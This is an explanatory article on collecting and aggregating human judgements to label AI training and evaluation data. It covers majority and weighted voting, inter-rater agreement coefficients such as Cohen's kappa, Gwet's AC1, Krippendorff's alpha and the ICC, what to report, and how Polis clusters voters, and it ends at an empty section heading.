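# Collective decision platforms and expert panels for labelling AI training and evaluation data: reliability, weighting and cost

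## How individual judgements become labels

Data labelling means attaching human judgements to the examples used to train or test an AI model. Some judgements can be checked against a known answer, such as whether a photograph shows a dog, but many cannot, such as which of two replies to a worried patient is better or whether a chatbot ought to take sides on a disputed law. For these, developers ask people, usually several of them, and combine the answers. Often those people are crowdworkers, who label items for pay through online marketplaces. Developers can also use more specialised sources, such as online platforms where large numbers of people vote on short statements and small panels of paid experts who grade what models write.

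The best-known use in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a text-generating model towards replies that people prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, people rank several of the model's outputs. Second, if more than one person ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings. Third, the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which scores any possible output. Fourth, the developer adjusts the first model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some newer methods keep the first two steps but then train the model directly on the preferences, without a reward model.

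Judgements can also enter training as principles. In constitutional AI, a model assesses outputs against a written list of principles, which somebody has to choose. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats that choice as an election in which the principles are the candidates and the set of winners is the constitution. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a looser process. The company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the public description of its intended model behaviour. It found broad agreement and made changes in response to the disagreements.

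In testing, the same kind of judgement is used to grade a model's reply or to set the official answer to a benchmark question. An error here does not change the model, but it misleads the people who rely on the test. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) collects estimates of wrong labels in widely used datasets: 5.8 per cent in ImageNet (objects in images), 6.1 per cent in the test portion of CoNLL-2003 (names in text), 23.9 per cent in TACRED (relations between things that a text mentions) and up to 30 per cent in GoEmotions (emotions in online comments). The GoEmotions figure is open to some doubt, because a comment may not express one correct emotion. Klie and colleagues would reply that it is often easy to see that a label is wrong even where no single label is right.

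### Reviewers, items and labels

A reviewer is anyone, expert or member of the public, who votes on, rates or grades an item. An item is a statement, a model's reply, or a reply paired with one grading criterion. An aggregation rule is the procedure for combining the reviewers' judgements of an item into a single recorded value, called the label. Some rules count certain reviewers' judgements more than others, and a reviewer's weight is the number that sets how much their judgement counts.

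Reliability is the extent to which a label would stay the same if somebody repeated the work, for example with other reviewers. Validity is how well the label captures what its makers intend. Klie and colleagues point out that validity requires reliability but does not follow from it, and that nobody can measure validity directly, so dataset builders measure agreement instead. Five nurses who learned from the same outdated handbook will agree with one another, and would again next month, but may still be wrong.

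Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a more exact account from psychology and survey research. They treat an observed judgement Y as the sum of a true value μ and an error ε, and define reliability as the share of the variation in Y that comes from differences in μ. They attribute some of the error to the item. For example, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" doesn't make clear whether the bird or the cage can talk. They attribute some to the reviewer, who may be strict, lenient or poorly trained, and the rest to temporary causes such as tiredness or distraction. Adding reviewers helps most with the temporary errors, which tend to cancel out, and much less when an item misleads nearly everyone in the same direction.

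### What makes a label wrong

All of this assumes that there is a true value, which depends on the question. Suppose a chatbot has answered a medical query. Whether the dose it gave exceeds the safe maximum is a matter of fact. Whether it should have told the user to see a doctor that day is a matter of professional judgement. Whether it should discuss assisted dying with an adult who raises the subject is largely a question of values.

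On a matter of fact, a wrong label is false no matter how many people voted for it. Coyne, who uses medication dosage as an example, says that reviewers of such questions supply evidence about something that is true regardless of what anyone believes. A majority vote is often good evidence. If an odd number of reviewers, at least three, are equally accurate, more likely to be right than wrong, and independent in their errors, the majority is right more often than any one of them would be (the reasoning goes back to Condorcet). But these conditions can fail, and when some reviewers are more accurate than others, the best of them may do better than the majority. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of methods for learning from disagreement, warns that the true experts may be in the minority on complex tasks.

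Professional judgement also has a standard, based on training, guidelines and accepted practice, but two competent people may apply it differently to the same case when they have incomplete information. A label that relies on this kind of judgement is wrong if informed practitioners would not defend it. A minority answer can still be defensible, so a developer who records another defensible answer as the only correct one introduces an error that the reviewers did not make.

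Coyne distinguishes two kinds of value judgement. In the first, a community's views set the standard, as when reviewers judge whether an expression is offensive. Reviewers' answers are evidence of those views, and a wrong label misreports them, most likely because the wrong people answered. In the second, reasonable people go on disagreeing and no objective or social standard settles the matter. Developers may then have reviewers apply the company's own preferences, or give them real authority as a kind of "mini-legislature". If reviewers have that authority, a label is wrong when the procedure was faulty, for example because the panel was unrepresentative or the count was unfair. Coyne concedes that a lone reviewer has no such authority, which requires a random or representative group and a developer willing to be bound by the result.

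A single item can mix all of these. Coyne proposes breaking the task into separate dimensions, each with its own reviewers, instructions and aggregation rule. This costs more, and he admits that somebody must still decide how much each dimension counts when they conflict.

### Platforms and panels

A collective decision platform, such as the open-source tool Polis, takes quick votes from many people, often on statements the participants wrote themselves. An expert panel is a few people who spend much longer on each item and usually grade it against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

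As a first approximation, platforms should handle questions of value and panels should handle everything else. A medical licence is a reason to trust a doctor about a dose, but it gives the doctor no extra say over whether chatbots should discuss assisted dying. However, a platform open to volunteers does not produce a representative sample just because it is large, so it does not automatically meet Coyne's condition for evidence of public opinion, let alone the condition for authority.

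Checks on reviewers also differ between facts and values. A gold question is an item the developer already has the answer to and mixes in with the others to test reviewers. Gold questions suit factual judgements, but a developer who uses them on value judgements removes people for holding the views they were recruited to express.

### Three aggregation rules

Let n reviewers judge an item, and let xᵢ be the judgement of reviewer i: 1 for agree and 0 for disagree, or a number of points where reviewers give marks. Under majority vote,

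label = agree if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ > n/2, and disagree if the sum is less than n/2.

An exact tie needs some further provision, such as calling in another reviewer. The mean score is

x̄ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n,

which for agree-or-disagree votes is just the share of reviewers who agree. A weighted vote gives reviewer i the weight wᵢ:

s = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

and the label is agree if s exceeds one half. With equal weights this is the majority vote again.

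Majority vote is the usual way to combine individual judgements into a label. Klie and colleagues examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets and found only three datasets whose makers reported using a probabilistic method, which estimates the most likely label with a statistical model.

Unequal weights have a cost, because they concentrate the decision in fewer hands. The effective panel size expresses this as the number of equally weighted reviewers whose weights would be as evenly spread:

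effective panel size = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

Five reviewers with equal weights have an effective panel size of 25/5 = 5. If one of them has weight 4 and the others weight 1, it is 64/20 = 3.2, and if one reviewer holds all the weight, it is 1. Statisticians call this the effective sample size, and *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) credits the formula to Kish, who published it in 1965. If you repeatedly pick two reviewers at random, making each pick independently and with chances in proportion to the weights, the effective panel size is the expected number of pairs you need to draw to get one in which both picks are the same person. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (Martino and Elvira, 2026) sets out this interpretation for weighted samples in general.

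Martino and Elvira also stress that the formula is limited because it depends only on the weights. Two samples with similar weights contribute the same whether they lie close together or far apart. On a panel, five equally weighted colleagues from one clinic would therefore count as five, even if they all held the same opinion.

### Five reviewers and one statement

To see how the rules differ, suppose five reviewers vote on the statement "The reply should ask what other medicines the user takes." This is mainly a question of professional judgement, but it also depends on facts (which medicines interact) and perhaps on values (how far a chatbot should question people about their health).

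| Reviewer | Vote | Accuracy on gold questions | Licensed | Trust score | Opinion group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agree | 0.9 | No | 0.30 | 1 |
| B | Agree | 0.8 | No | 0.25 | 1 |
| C | Disagree | 0.6 | Yes | 0.20 | 1 |
| D | Disagree | 0.6 | Yes | 0.15 | 2 |
| E | Disagree | 0.6 | No | 0.10 | 2 |

A trust score is a weight based on other people's endorsements of a reviewer or on the reviewer's record on the platform. The opinion groups are based on how people voted on other statements, so C can be in the same group as A and B and still disagree with them here.

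Majority vote uses only the second column and gives the label "disagree", by 3 to 2. Other rules use the remaining columns, and some of them give a different label from the same votes.

The label is fragile even under majority vote. These five people could form ten different panels of three, and the three panels containing both A and B would return "agree". *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) shows how this fragility can carry over into comparisons between AI systems. If a label depends on one vote, leaving out some reviewers at random can flip it, which changes the score of the system that produced the reply. The ranking can change only if the systems' scores are already close, a condition that the paper's proof sketch uses but its formal statement omits.

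### Whether to keep the disagreement

A 3-to-2 split and a 5-to-0 vote produce the same majority label, and a growing number of researchers object to that. The alternative is a soft label, which records the share of votes for each answer, such as 40 per cent agree and 60 per cent disagree for the 3-to-2 split. Keeping each reviewer's vote separately also records who dissented.

Evidence suggests that much disagreement between reviewers is not due to carelessness. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had native speakers of Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic judge whether YouTube comments were sexist, with three reviewers for each of 6,731 comments. Every reviewer scored between 95 and 100 per cent on the gold questions, but the trios split on 34 per cent of the comments. Within the Moroccan trio, one reviewer labelled 33 per cent of comments sexist and another labelled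 55 per cent. Bazaid and Zubiaga acknowledge that the gold questions were clear cases, so high scores on them could show that reviewers were paying attention, but not how each reviewer judged borderline comments.

Chew and colleagues reanalysed a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Two months later, the same people reassessed the pooled labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. When an error was defined as a departure from the consensus label, the odds of one were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. When it was defined as a label that the person later rejected, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. People had disagreed with the consensus and, on reflection, stood by their labels. Some of the ninefold difference arises because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items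 partly from the pattern of labels, but that does not explain why people were less likely to reject their own labels on those items.

Discarding the spread of votes also affects testing. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that combined labels can build a majority bias into a benchmark, and recommends testing models separately on agreed and disputed items. The choice of target can also change rankings. In a 2023 competition on detecting sexism, described by Bazaid and Zubiaga, the team that ranked first when scored against majority labels ranked between 14th and 16th when scored against the spread of votes.

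In practice, individual judgements eventually have to be reduced to a single result. A reward model has to give each output a score, a leaderboard has to rank one system above another, and a constitution has to include or exclude each principle. Soft labels also have drawbacks. When Bazaid and Zubiaga trained models on them, the average score for matching the majority label barely changed (0.774, against 0.765 with majority labels). The models' predictions moved closer to the spread of votes on contested comments but further from it on unanimous ones, and the models could not reliably identify which comments were contested.

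Bonagiri and colleagues propose a compromise that discards information later in the process. Their method uses the votes and each reviewer's habits to estimate the probability of each level of quality, then awards credit in proportion. A reply with a 70 per cent chance of being correct, 20 per cent of being partly correct and 10 per cent of being incorrect earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8. A system's score is still a single number, the average of these credits, but one reviewer's absence cannot change a reply's credit from 0 to 1. The method assumes that each reply has a true level of quality, which suits questions of fact better than questions of value.

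Coyne thinks a yes-or-no label is inappropriate for values when the aim is to learn what a community believes, since the developer then wants to estimate the spread of opinion. That seems right, and a developer who needs a single number can still have one. Individual votes cannot be recovered from a majority label, but storing them costs almost nothing once reviewers have cast them, and the developer can then compute a majority, a mean or a weighted score as each use requires.

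## How agreement between reviewers is measured

The obvious first check on reviewers' stored votes is percent agreement, the share of items on which two reviewers give the same answer. With more than two reviewers, you take the share of all possible pairs that match on each item. Reviewers A to E, who split 3 to 2 on the statement about other medicines, form ten pairs. Four of these match (A with B, and C, D and E with one another), so agreement on that statement is 40 per cent. This is the lowest possible figure for five people answering yes or no. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) gives the minimum for an odd number n of reviewers as (n − 1)/2n. The figure can fall to zero only with two reviewers.

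Percent agreement is easy to understand but hard to interpret, because people who pay no attention also agree some of the time. Two reviewers who toss a coin for every item will match on about half of them. If each says yes to a random nine items in ten without reading any, they will match on about 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Statisticians have proposed many coefficients to correct for this chance agreement, which differ mainly in how they estimate it.

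### Two ways to agree on 90 statements

Most of the coefficients have the form

coefficient = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The top line is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom line is the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at the chance level gives 0, and anything worse is negative.

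Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, suits two reviewers who sort the same items into categories. It calculates chance from each reviewer's own habits. If one says yes to a share p₁ of the items and the other to a share p₂, then

Pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Gwet's AC1, a rival from the early 2000s, has the same form but a different estimate of chance. For yes-or-no judgements it is

Pₑ = 2p(1 − p),

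where p is the average of p₁ and p₂.

Now suppose that two reviewers judge 100 statements and agree on 90 of them. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 45 | 85 |
| Both say no | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement under kappa | 0.50 | 0.82 |
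| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Chance agreement under AC1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

In the balanced set, each reviewer says yes half the time, so chance would produce 50 matches. The reviewers achieved 40 of the remaining 50, which gives a kappa of 0.80. In the skewed set, each reviewer says yes to 90 statements, so chance would produce 82 matches. The reviewers achieved only 8 of the remaining 18.

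When one reviewer answers "no", the other also answers "no" in 45 of 50 cases in the balanced set, but in 5 of 10 cases in the skewed set. If "no" marks the unsafe replies that the developer is trying to find, the reviewers of the skewed set are much less useful than those of the balanced set, and percent agreement does not reveal this difference.

Real data often look like the skewed set. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which two psychiatrists judged whether clinical notes held enough information for a diagnosis. They agreed on 90.4 per cent of notes, with a kappa of 0.593 and an AC1 of 0.874.

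### What counts as chance

Kappa's estimate of chance agreement is how often two reviewers would agree if they answered every item independently, each keeping their usual rates of yes and no. Kilem Gwet, who devised AC1, argues in *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* that this is unrealistic because reviewers have good reasons for their answers on textbook cases and guess only on hard ones, so they can agree by chance only on those.

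Nobody knows which items those are, so AC1 estimates their share from the balance of answers. Vach and Gerke (2023) explain in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa* that Gwet approximates the probability that at least one reviewer guessed as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of yes answers. A guess produces a match half the time, so the probability of a lucky match is 2p(1 − p). For the skewed set, this implies guessing on 36 statements and 18 lucky matches. For the balanced set, it implies guessing on all 100 statements, which is hard to believe in general, because a set of fifty obvious yeses and fifty obvious noes is also balanced and contains no hard items.

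Vach and Gerke's more basic objection is that 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two reviewers will disagree if they answer independently and each say yes with probability p. AC1 therefore compares the observed agreement with an expected disagreement, and for a given percent agreement it rises as the answers become more lopsided. The two people who say yes to nine items in ten without reading them have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78. Two reviewers who each say yes 90 per cent of the time must agree on at least 80 per cent of items, and Vach and Gerke calculate that at this minimum kappa is −0.11 while AC1 is still 0.76.

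One argument for AC1 is that kappa behaves erratically when one answer dominates. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for one quality rating, although exact agreement was 78.6 per cent and no two scores were more than a point apart. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which AC1 often varied less than kappa from sample to sample. But people who never read the items can score 0.78 on AC1, so its steadiness is not much use. An alternative, the Brennan–Prediger coefficient, fixes chance agreement at 0.5 for yes-or-no items. It gives 0.80 for both sets in the table, but it also gives 0.64 for the people who don't read the items.

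Researchers interpret a low kappa on skewed data in opposite ways. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, kappa fell to 0.000 on some subsets because one reviewer had given the same answer every time. The paper attributes this to a known flaw in kappa and treats the high AC1 and percent agreement as evidence of strong reliability. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) compares three AI models used as graders, which had high percent agreement on a category that almost no answer belonged to. It concludes from the low kappas that the models did not agree on which answers did belong.

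When one reviewer always says yes, Pₒ and Pₑ both equal the other reviewer's rate of yes, so kappa is zero. The first reviewer may have judged every item with care, but someone who answered yes without reading any of them would have left the same record. No coefficient can distinguish these two cases, so the remedy is to collect more items that deserve a no.

A further question is whether agreement on the common answer should count at all. Menzner and Leidner use the example of a drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. People may disagree about which it shows, but they will all agree that it doesn't show a horse, and adding more irrelevant animals to the list will raise agreement. On the other hand, an engineer who leaves nearly every box blank on an aircraft inspection checklist is doing valuable work if they really checked. A long rubric raises the same problem. If most of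 its criteria are met by almost no reply, overall agreement will be high even where reviewers dispute every criterion that matters, so agreement should also be measured separately for each criterion.

### More reviewers, scales and missing ratings

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to a larger panel. If n reviewers judge item i and nᵢⱼ of them choose category j, the agreement on that item is

Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

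For the 3-to-2 split, Pᵢ is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.4, the same 40 per cent as before. Pₒ is the average of Pᵢ over all items, and Pₑ is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all reviewers' pooled answers. The chance correction is meaningful only with several items, because a single item cannot show whether reviewers can tell items apart.

On a scale, a near miss is better than a wide one. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, but only for two reviewers. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. Its form is

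α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement within items and Dₑ is the disagreement you would get by pairing judgements at random from the whole pool. The user chooses how to measure the distance between two judgements. For categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For scores with equal steps, the distance is the square of the difference, so that a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

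Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with four reviewers, twelve items and seven of the 48 ratings missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the ratings are treated as names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as scores with equal steps. An item that only one person rated is excluded because there is no other rating to compare it with, but alpha can still be calculated when other ratings are missing. Alpha therefore suits voting platforms, where most participants see only some of the statements.

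Alpha and Cohen's kappa estimate chance agreement differently, even with two reviewers, plain categories and no missing answers. Alpha pools the reviewers' answers first, as Fleiss' kappa does, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each reviewer's answers separately. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, is therefore not quite right to describe the two as equivalent in this case. In the skewed set the difference is trivial (alpha is 0.447 and Cohen's kappa is 0.444) because both reviewers say yes equally often. If one reviewer said yes to all 100 statements and the other to 50, Cohen's kappa would be 0 and alpha about −0.33.

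The table below is based mainly on James's survey, which also covers measures for tasks such as marking passages of text.

| Measure | Reviewers | Judgements | Missing ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two, or averaged over pairs | Categories | Compare only the items both judged |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Categories; weighted version for ordered scales | No |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more | Categories | No; needs equal numbers per item |
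| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Categories, ranks or scores | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Categories; AC2 for ordered scales | Yes |
| ICC | Two or more | Scores | Yes, in some forms |

### One reviewer or the average of several

The last measure in the table, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), is for numerical scores. It estimates reliability as Chew and colleagues define it. For a single reviewer it is

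ICC₁ = V(items) / [V(items) + V(reviewers) + V(error)],

where V(items) is the variation due to real differences between items and V(reviewers) is the variation due to some reviewers being stricter than others. If the label is the average of k reviewers' scores, strictness and random error partly cancel out, and the formula becomes

ICCₖ = V(items) / [V(items) + (V(reviewers) + V(error))/k].

Suppose one reviewer gives three replies 4, 6 and 8 points, and another gives them 2, 4 and 6. The variance between replies is 4, the variance between the reviewers' averages is 2, and there is no other error. The ICC is 4/(4 + 2) = 0.67 for one reviewer and 4/(4 + 2/2) = 0.80 for the average of two.

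Some forms of the ICC give a third figure, because they ignore constant differences in strictness and measure only consistency. These two reviewers rank the replies identically with identical gaps, so their consistency score is a perfect 1. Consistency may be enough for a leaderboard on which the same people grade every system, but if different people grade different systems, a strict grader will lower a system's score. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both the consistency and absolute-agreement versions, because a higher consistency figure is a sign of systematic bias between reviewers.

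One person's scores can be much less reliable than the average of several people's scores. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, studied WordSim-353, a benchmark in which 13 people scored the similarity of 353 pairs of words and users see only the averages. The ICC was 0.590 for one person's scores and 0.950 for the average of 13. To check this with new data, they had the whole benchmark rated twice more, with 13 new judgements per pair each time. Alpha was 0.574 for individual scores from the two repeats and 0.940 for the averages.

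The Spearman–Brown formula links the two figures:

ICCₖ = k × ICC₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × ICC₁].

Developers can rearrange the Spearman–Brown formula to find how many reviewers they need for a given reliability. The formula implies that a large enough panel can get a high reliability score even if its reviewers hardly agree with each other. For example, an ICC₁ of 0.10 means that individual reviewers hardly agree, but the average of 100 of their ratings has a reliability of 0.92.

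A report that gives "the ICC" without saying which one is therefore almost uninformative. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three people graded chatbots' replies. The ICC for quality was 0.52 for a single grader and 0.77 for the average of all three, and for accuracy it was 0.25 and 0.50. The study reports both sets of figures, but a less careful one could have reported only the higher set. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of the ICC and ask researchers to name the one they used.

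The right figure depends on how the developer makes the labels. If every label is the average of three scores, the figure for averaged scores is correct, and the figure for a single reviewer understates the reliability of the data. Menzner and Leidner describe a common way to save money, in which reviewers all judge one shared batch and then divide the remaining items between them. Each of the remaining labels comes from one person, so the figure for a single reviewer applies to them, even if the report on the shared batch gave the figure for averaged scores.

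Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting the reliability of both single ratings and averaged ratings, because the first describes the labelling process and the second describes the data that people use. They knew of no formula for majority votes equivalent to the one for averages. Researchers can still have a second panel repeat the work and compare the two sets of labels, or simulate a second panel by resampling the existing votes. On the original WordSim scores, resampling gave 0.953, almost the same as the formula's result.

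### Where the cut-offs come from

Kappa values are usually interpreted using the scale in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which rates a kappa of 0.44 as moderate. Values up to 0.20 are slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch wanted consistent wording for an example in which two neurologists had diagnosed multiple sclerosis from patients' records. They described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered no evidence that labels with a kappa above a given threshold are safe to use.

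The boundaries have since become pass marks, but people disagree on which to use. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* calls 0.60 an industry standard for strong agreement, but adds in a footnote that many texts argue for 0.80. The ICC has at least two scales. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* gives one from Cicchetti and Sparrow, with boundaries at 0.40, 0.60 and 0.75, and one from Koo and Li, with boundaries at 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. It notes that no value is a standard acceptable level. An ICC of 0.80 is excellent on the first scale and good on the second. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* mixes the two up, crediting Koo and Li with Cicchetti and Sparrow's boundaries.

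Switching to a different coefficient can also move a result into a better band. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, the same decisions had a kappa of 0.630 (substantial) and an AC1 of 0.885 (almost perfect). Landis and Koch devised the bands for kappa. Vach and Gerke object to using them for AC1, because AC1 is nearly always higher than kappa when the two reviewers say yes at similar rates.

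Sampling error makes the bands even less meaningful. With only 100 statements, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for kappa of about 0.68 to 0.92 in the balanced set and about 0.16 to 0.73 in the skewed set. The interval for the skewed set covers every band from slight to substantial.

It makes more sense to judge agreement by what the labels are for, as *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* suggests. A developer training a model on many labels may be able to tolerate random errors that would ruin a test meant to distinguish two systems whose scores differ by one point. If the labels decide which medical replies are safe, agreement on the unsafe ones matters far more than overall agreement.

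### From agreement to good labels

Suppose that agreement is high on any coefficient you like. Many people would go straight from there to the conclusion that the labels are good, but the argument needs several premises:

1. The reviewers matched more often than chance would explain, without copying or conferring.
2. They matched because they had all recognised the quality that the label is meant to record.
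3. The items they judged together are like the items in the rest of the dataset.
4. Therefore, the labels in the dataset are mostly right.

An agreement coefficient is relevant only to premise 1, and it cannot show on its own whether that premise is true. If reviewers discussed the items before giving their final scores, they do agree, but their scores are no longer independent.

Premise 2 is the weakest. The five nurses with the outdated handbook agree because they share a mistake, and James warns that homogeneous groups of experts may agree closely while amplifying a shared bias. James also cites research in which tight deadlines led people to make superficial judgements, and suggests that this can inflate agreement. For instance, hurried reviewers might all prefer the longer of two replies, which would give them a high kappa.

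Rubrics can also produce agreement about the wrong thing. A vague criterion such as "the reply is appropriate" often lowers agreement because reviewers interpret it differently. But if hardly any reply is bad enough to fail, reviewers pass almost everything and percent agreement rises. More specific wording does not always fix the problem. Reviewers can agree much more easily on "the reply mentions a doctor" than on "the reply sends the user to a doctor when the symptoms call for it", but a reply can meet the first criterion by mentioning a doctor in a useless closing line.

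Reviewers' agreement on a shared batch overstates their agreement on the rest of the data when the shared batch is easier. If Bazaid and Zubiaga had measured agreement only on clear cases like their gold questions, they would not have known how often their reviewers would disagree on the other comments.

When two reviewers disagree on a factual yes-or-no question, one of them is right and the other is wrong. If they agree on 90 items out of 100, each of the other ten contributes one correct answer and one error, so their average accuracy can be at most 95 per cent. It could be as low as 5 per cent, if they are both wrong on all 90. High agreement therefore allows for high accuracy but does not guarantee it. In the five-person example, C, D and E agree with one another and so do A and B, but this does not tell us which group is right.

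Better evidence for premise 2 has to come from outside the panel, such as a known answer, a later outcome or a different kind of reviewer. The labelling company Scale uses gold questions rated by experts for this purpose. These help when the experts know the answer, but if the experts only agree with each other, their ratings are open to the same doubts as the panel's.

Low agreement between reviewers is evidence of bad labels when the question is factual, because somebody must be wrong, but not when the question is about values. If 60 per cent of a population say yes to every statement in a set and 40 per cent say no, all with complete conviction, two people picked at random will match 52 per cent of the time. That is exactly the chance level, so Fleiss' kappa is about zero, as it would be if the reviewers had answered at random. Yet a large new panel from the same population would again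 come out close to 60 per cent, so a soft label of 0.6 is highly reliable for a developer who wants to know what people think. James mentions research that found large differences between countries in which English posts people label as hate speech, and giving reviewers more training is not obviously the right response to those differences.

When reviewers disagree, asking the same people again later, as in the dataset that Chew and colleagues reanalysed, helps to rule out carelessness. If their answers stay the same, they may hold different values or have read the instructions differently, and asking for their reasons can help to show which.

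### What to report

James asks researchers to report a confidence interval with every coefficient, along with the number of reviewers, how the work was divided between them, any missing ratings, and how common each label was. He also wants reports to cover the reviewers' backgrounds and training, and evidence of validity, such as ambiguous examples or a comparison with an outside reference. Menzner and Leidner add that researchers should choose the main coefficient before they see the results, then report at least one alternative. Otherwise, researchers could choose whether to report agreement on the skewed set as 0.44 or 0.88 after seeing both results.

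A good report on the skewed set could be short: "Two reviewers independently judged all 100 statements. They agreed on 90, and each said yes to 90. Cohen's kappa, which we chose in advance, was 0.44 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.73); AC1 was 0.88. At least one reviewer said no to 15 statements, and both said no to 5." The last sentence of this example shows readers who care about the noes that the reviewers have not yet settled what deserves one. For scores, the report should also name the form of the ICC and give the values for one reviewer and for the average.

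## Scoring statements by public vote

Polis, an open-source tool for voting on short statements, dates from 2012. Activists, researchers and governments have since used it to find out what people think about contested questions. In Taiwan, civic technologists used it in 2015 to consult the public about Uber. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, used it in 2023 to collect rules for a chatbot. Polis is meant to show how people divide and what they support despite their divisions, so low agreement on a statement does not mean that anything has gone wrong.

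### From votes to opinion groups

An organiser starts a Polis conversation by posting an open question and some seed statements, so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements of up to 140 characters for others to vote on. Under strict moderation, a new statement appears only after the organiser approves it. Without strict moderation, it appears immediately, and the organiser can remove it later.

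Participants do not choose which statement comes next. Polis picks one at random, with chances in proportion to each statement's priority, which Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, define as

priority = [a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]².

Here a and p are the estimated shares of voters who agree and who pass, E measures how strongly the statement separates people, and N is the number of votes so far. The last factor raises the scores of new statements, starting at 9 before anyone has voted and falling towards 1 as votes arrive.

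The first factor favours popular statements, and its effect is large. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, a study of 119 Polis conversations, calculates that after ten votes a statement everyone supports is 121 times as likely to come up as one everyone rejects, if they separate people equally. Polis therefore gathers the least evidence about statements that start badly. (From March 2025 to July 2026 a bug gave all statements the same priority.)

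Polis stores votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, using 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most of the table can be blank. Gelauff found that in conversations where organisers kept admitting new statements, the median participant voted on about 15 per cent of the available statements. Polis fills each blank with the average vote on that statement and generally leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.

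With 100 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 100 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the two directions in which participants differ most, which become the axes of a flat map. People who cast few votes land near the middle because their rows consist mostly of averages. To correct for this, Polis multiplies their distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number they voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre.

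Polis then finds clusters on the map using k-means. This method places a chosen number of centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of the people assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis tries two to five groups and picks the number that separates people most cleanly.

In the Uber consultation, 1,238 people cast enough votes to be included in the analysis, and they fell into two groups, one in favour of Uber and one against it. The groups disagreed about whether Uber was already sufficiently regulated, but both wanted drivers to have liability insurance. Polis identified the groups and their points of agreement and disagreement from the votes alone, without using the meaning of the statements.

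The groups are less reliable than they look on the map. Small and colleagues report that the two axes of the Uber map captured 22 and 6.2 per cent of the variation in votes, so Polis grouped people using just over a quarter of that variation. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) adds that principal component analysis is not designed for yes-or-no data, and that some people can be placed in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

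Polis also starts each update from the result of the previous one, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff could not reproduce the groups from the published data. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, the result matched Polis's number in 70 of 112 conversations and was usually higher in the rest. Gelauff does not claim that the recalculated numbers are better. The software never considers fewer than two groups, so it looks for a division even when participants have no significant one.

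### Group-aware consensus

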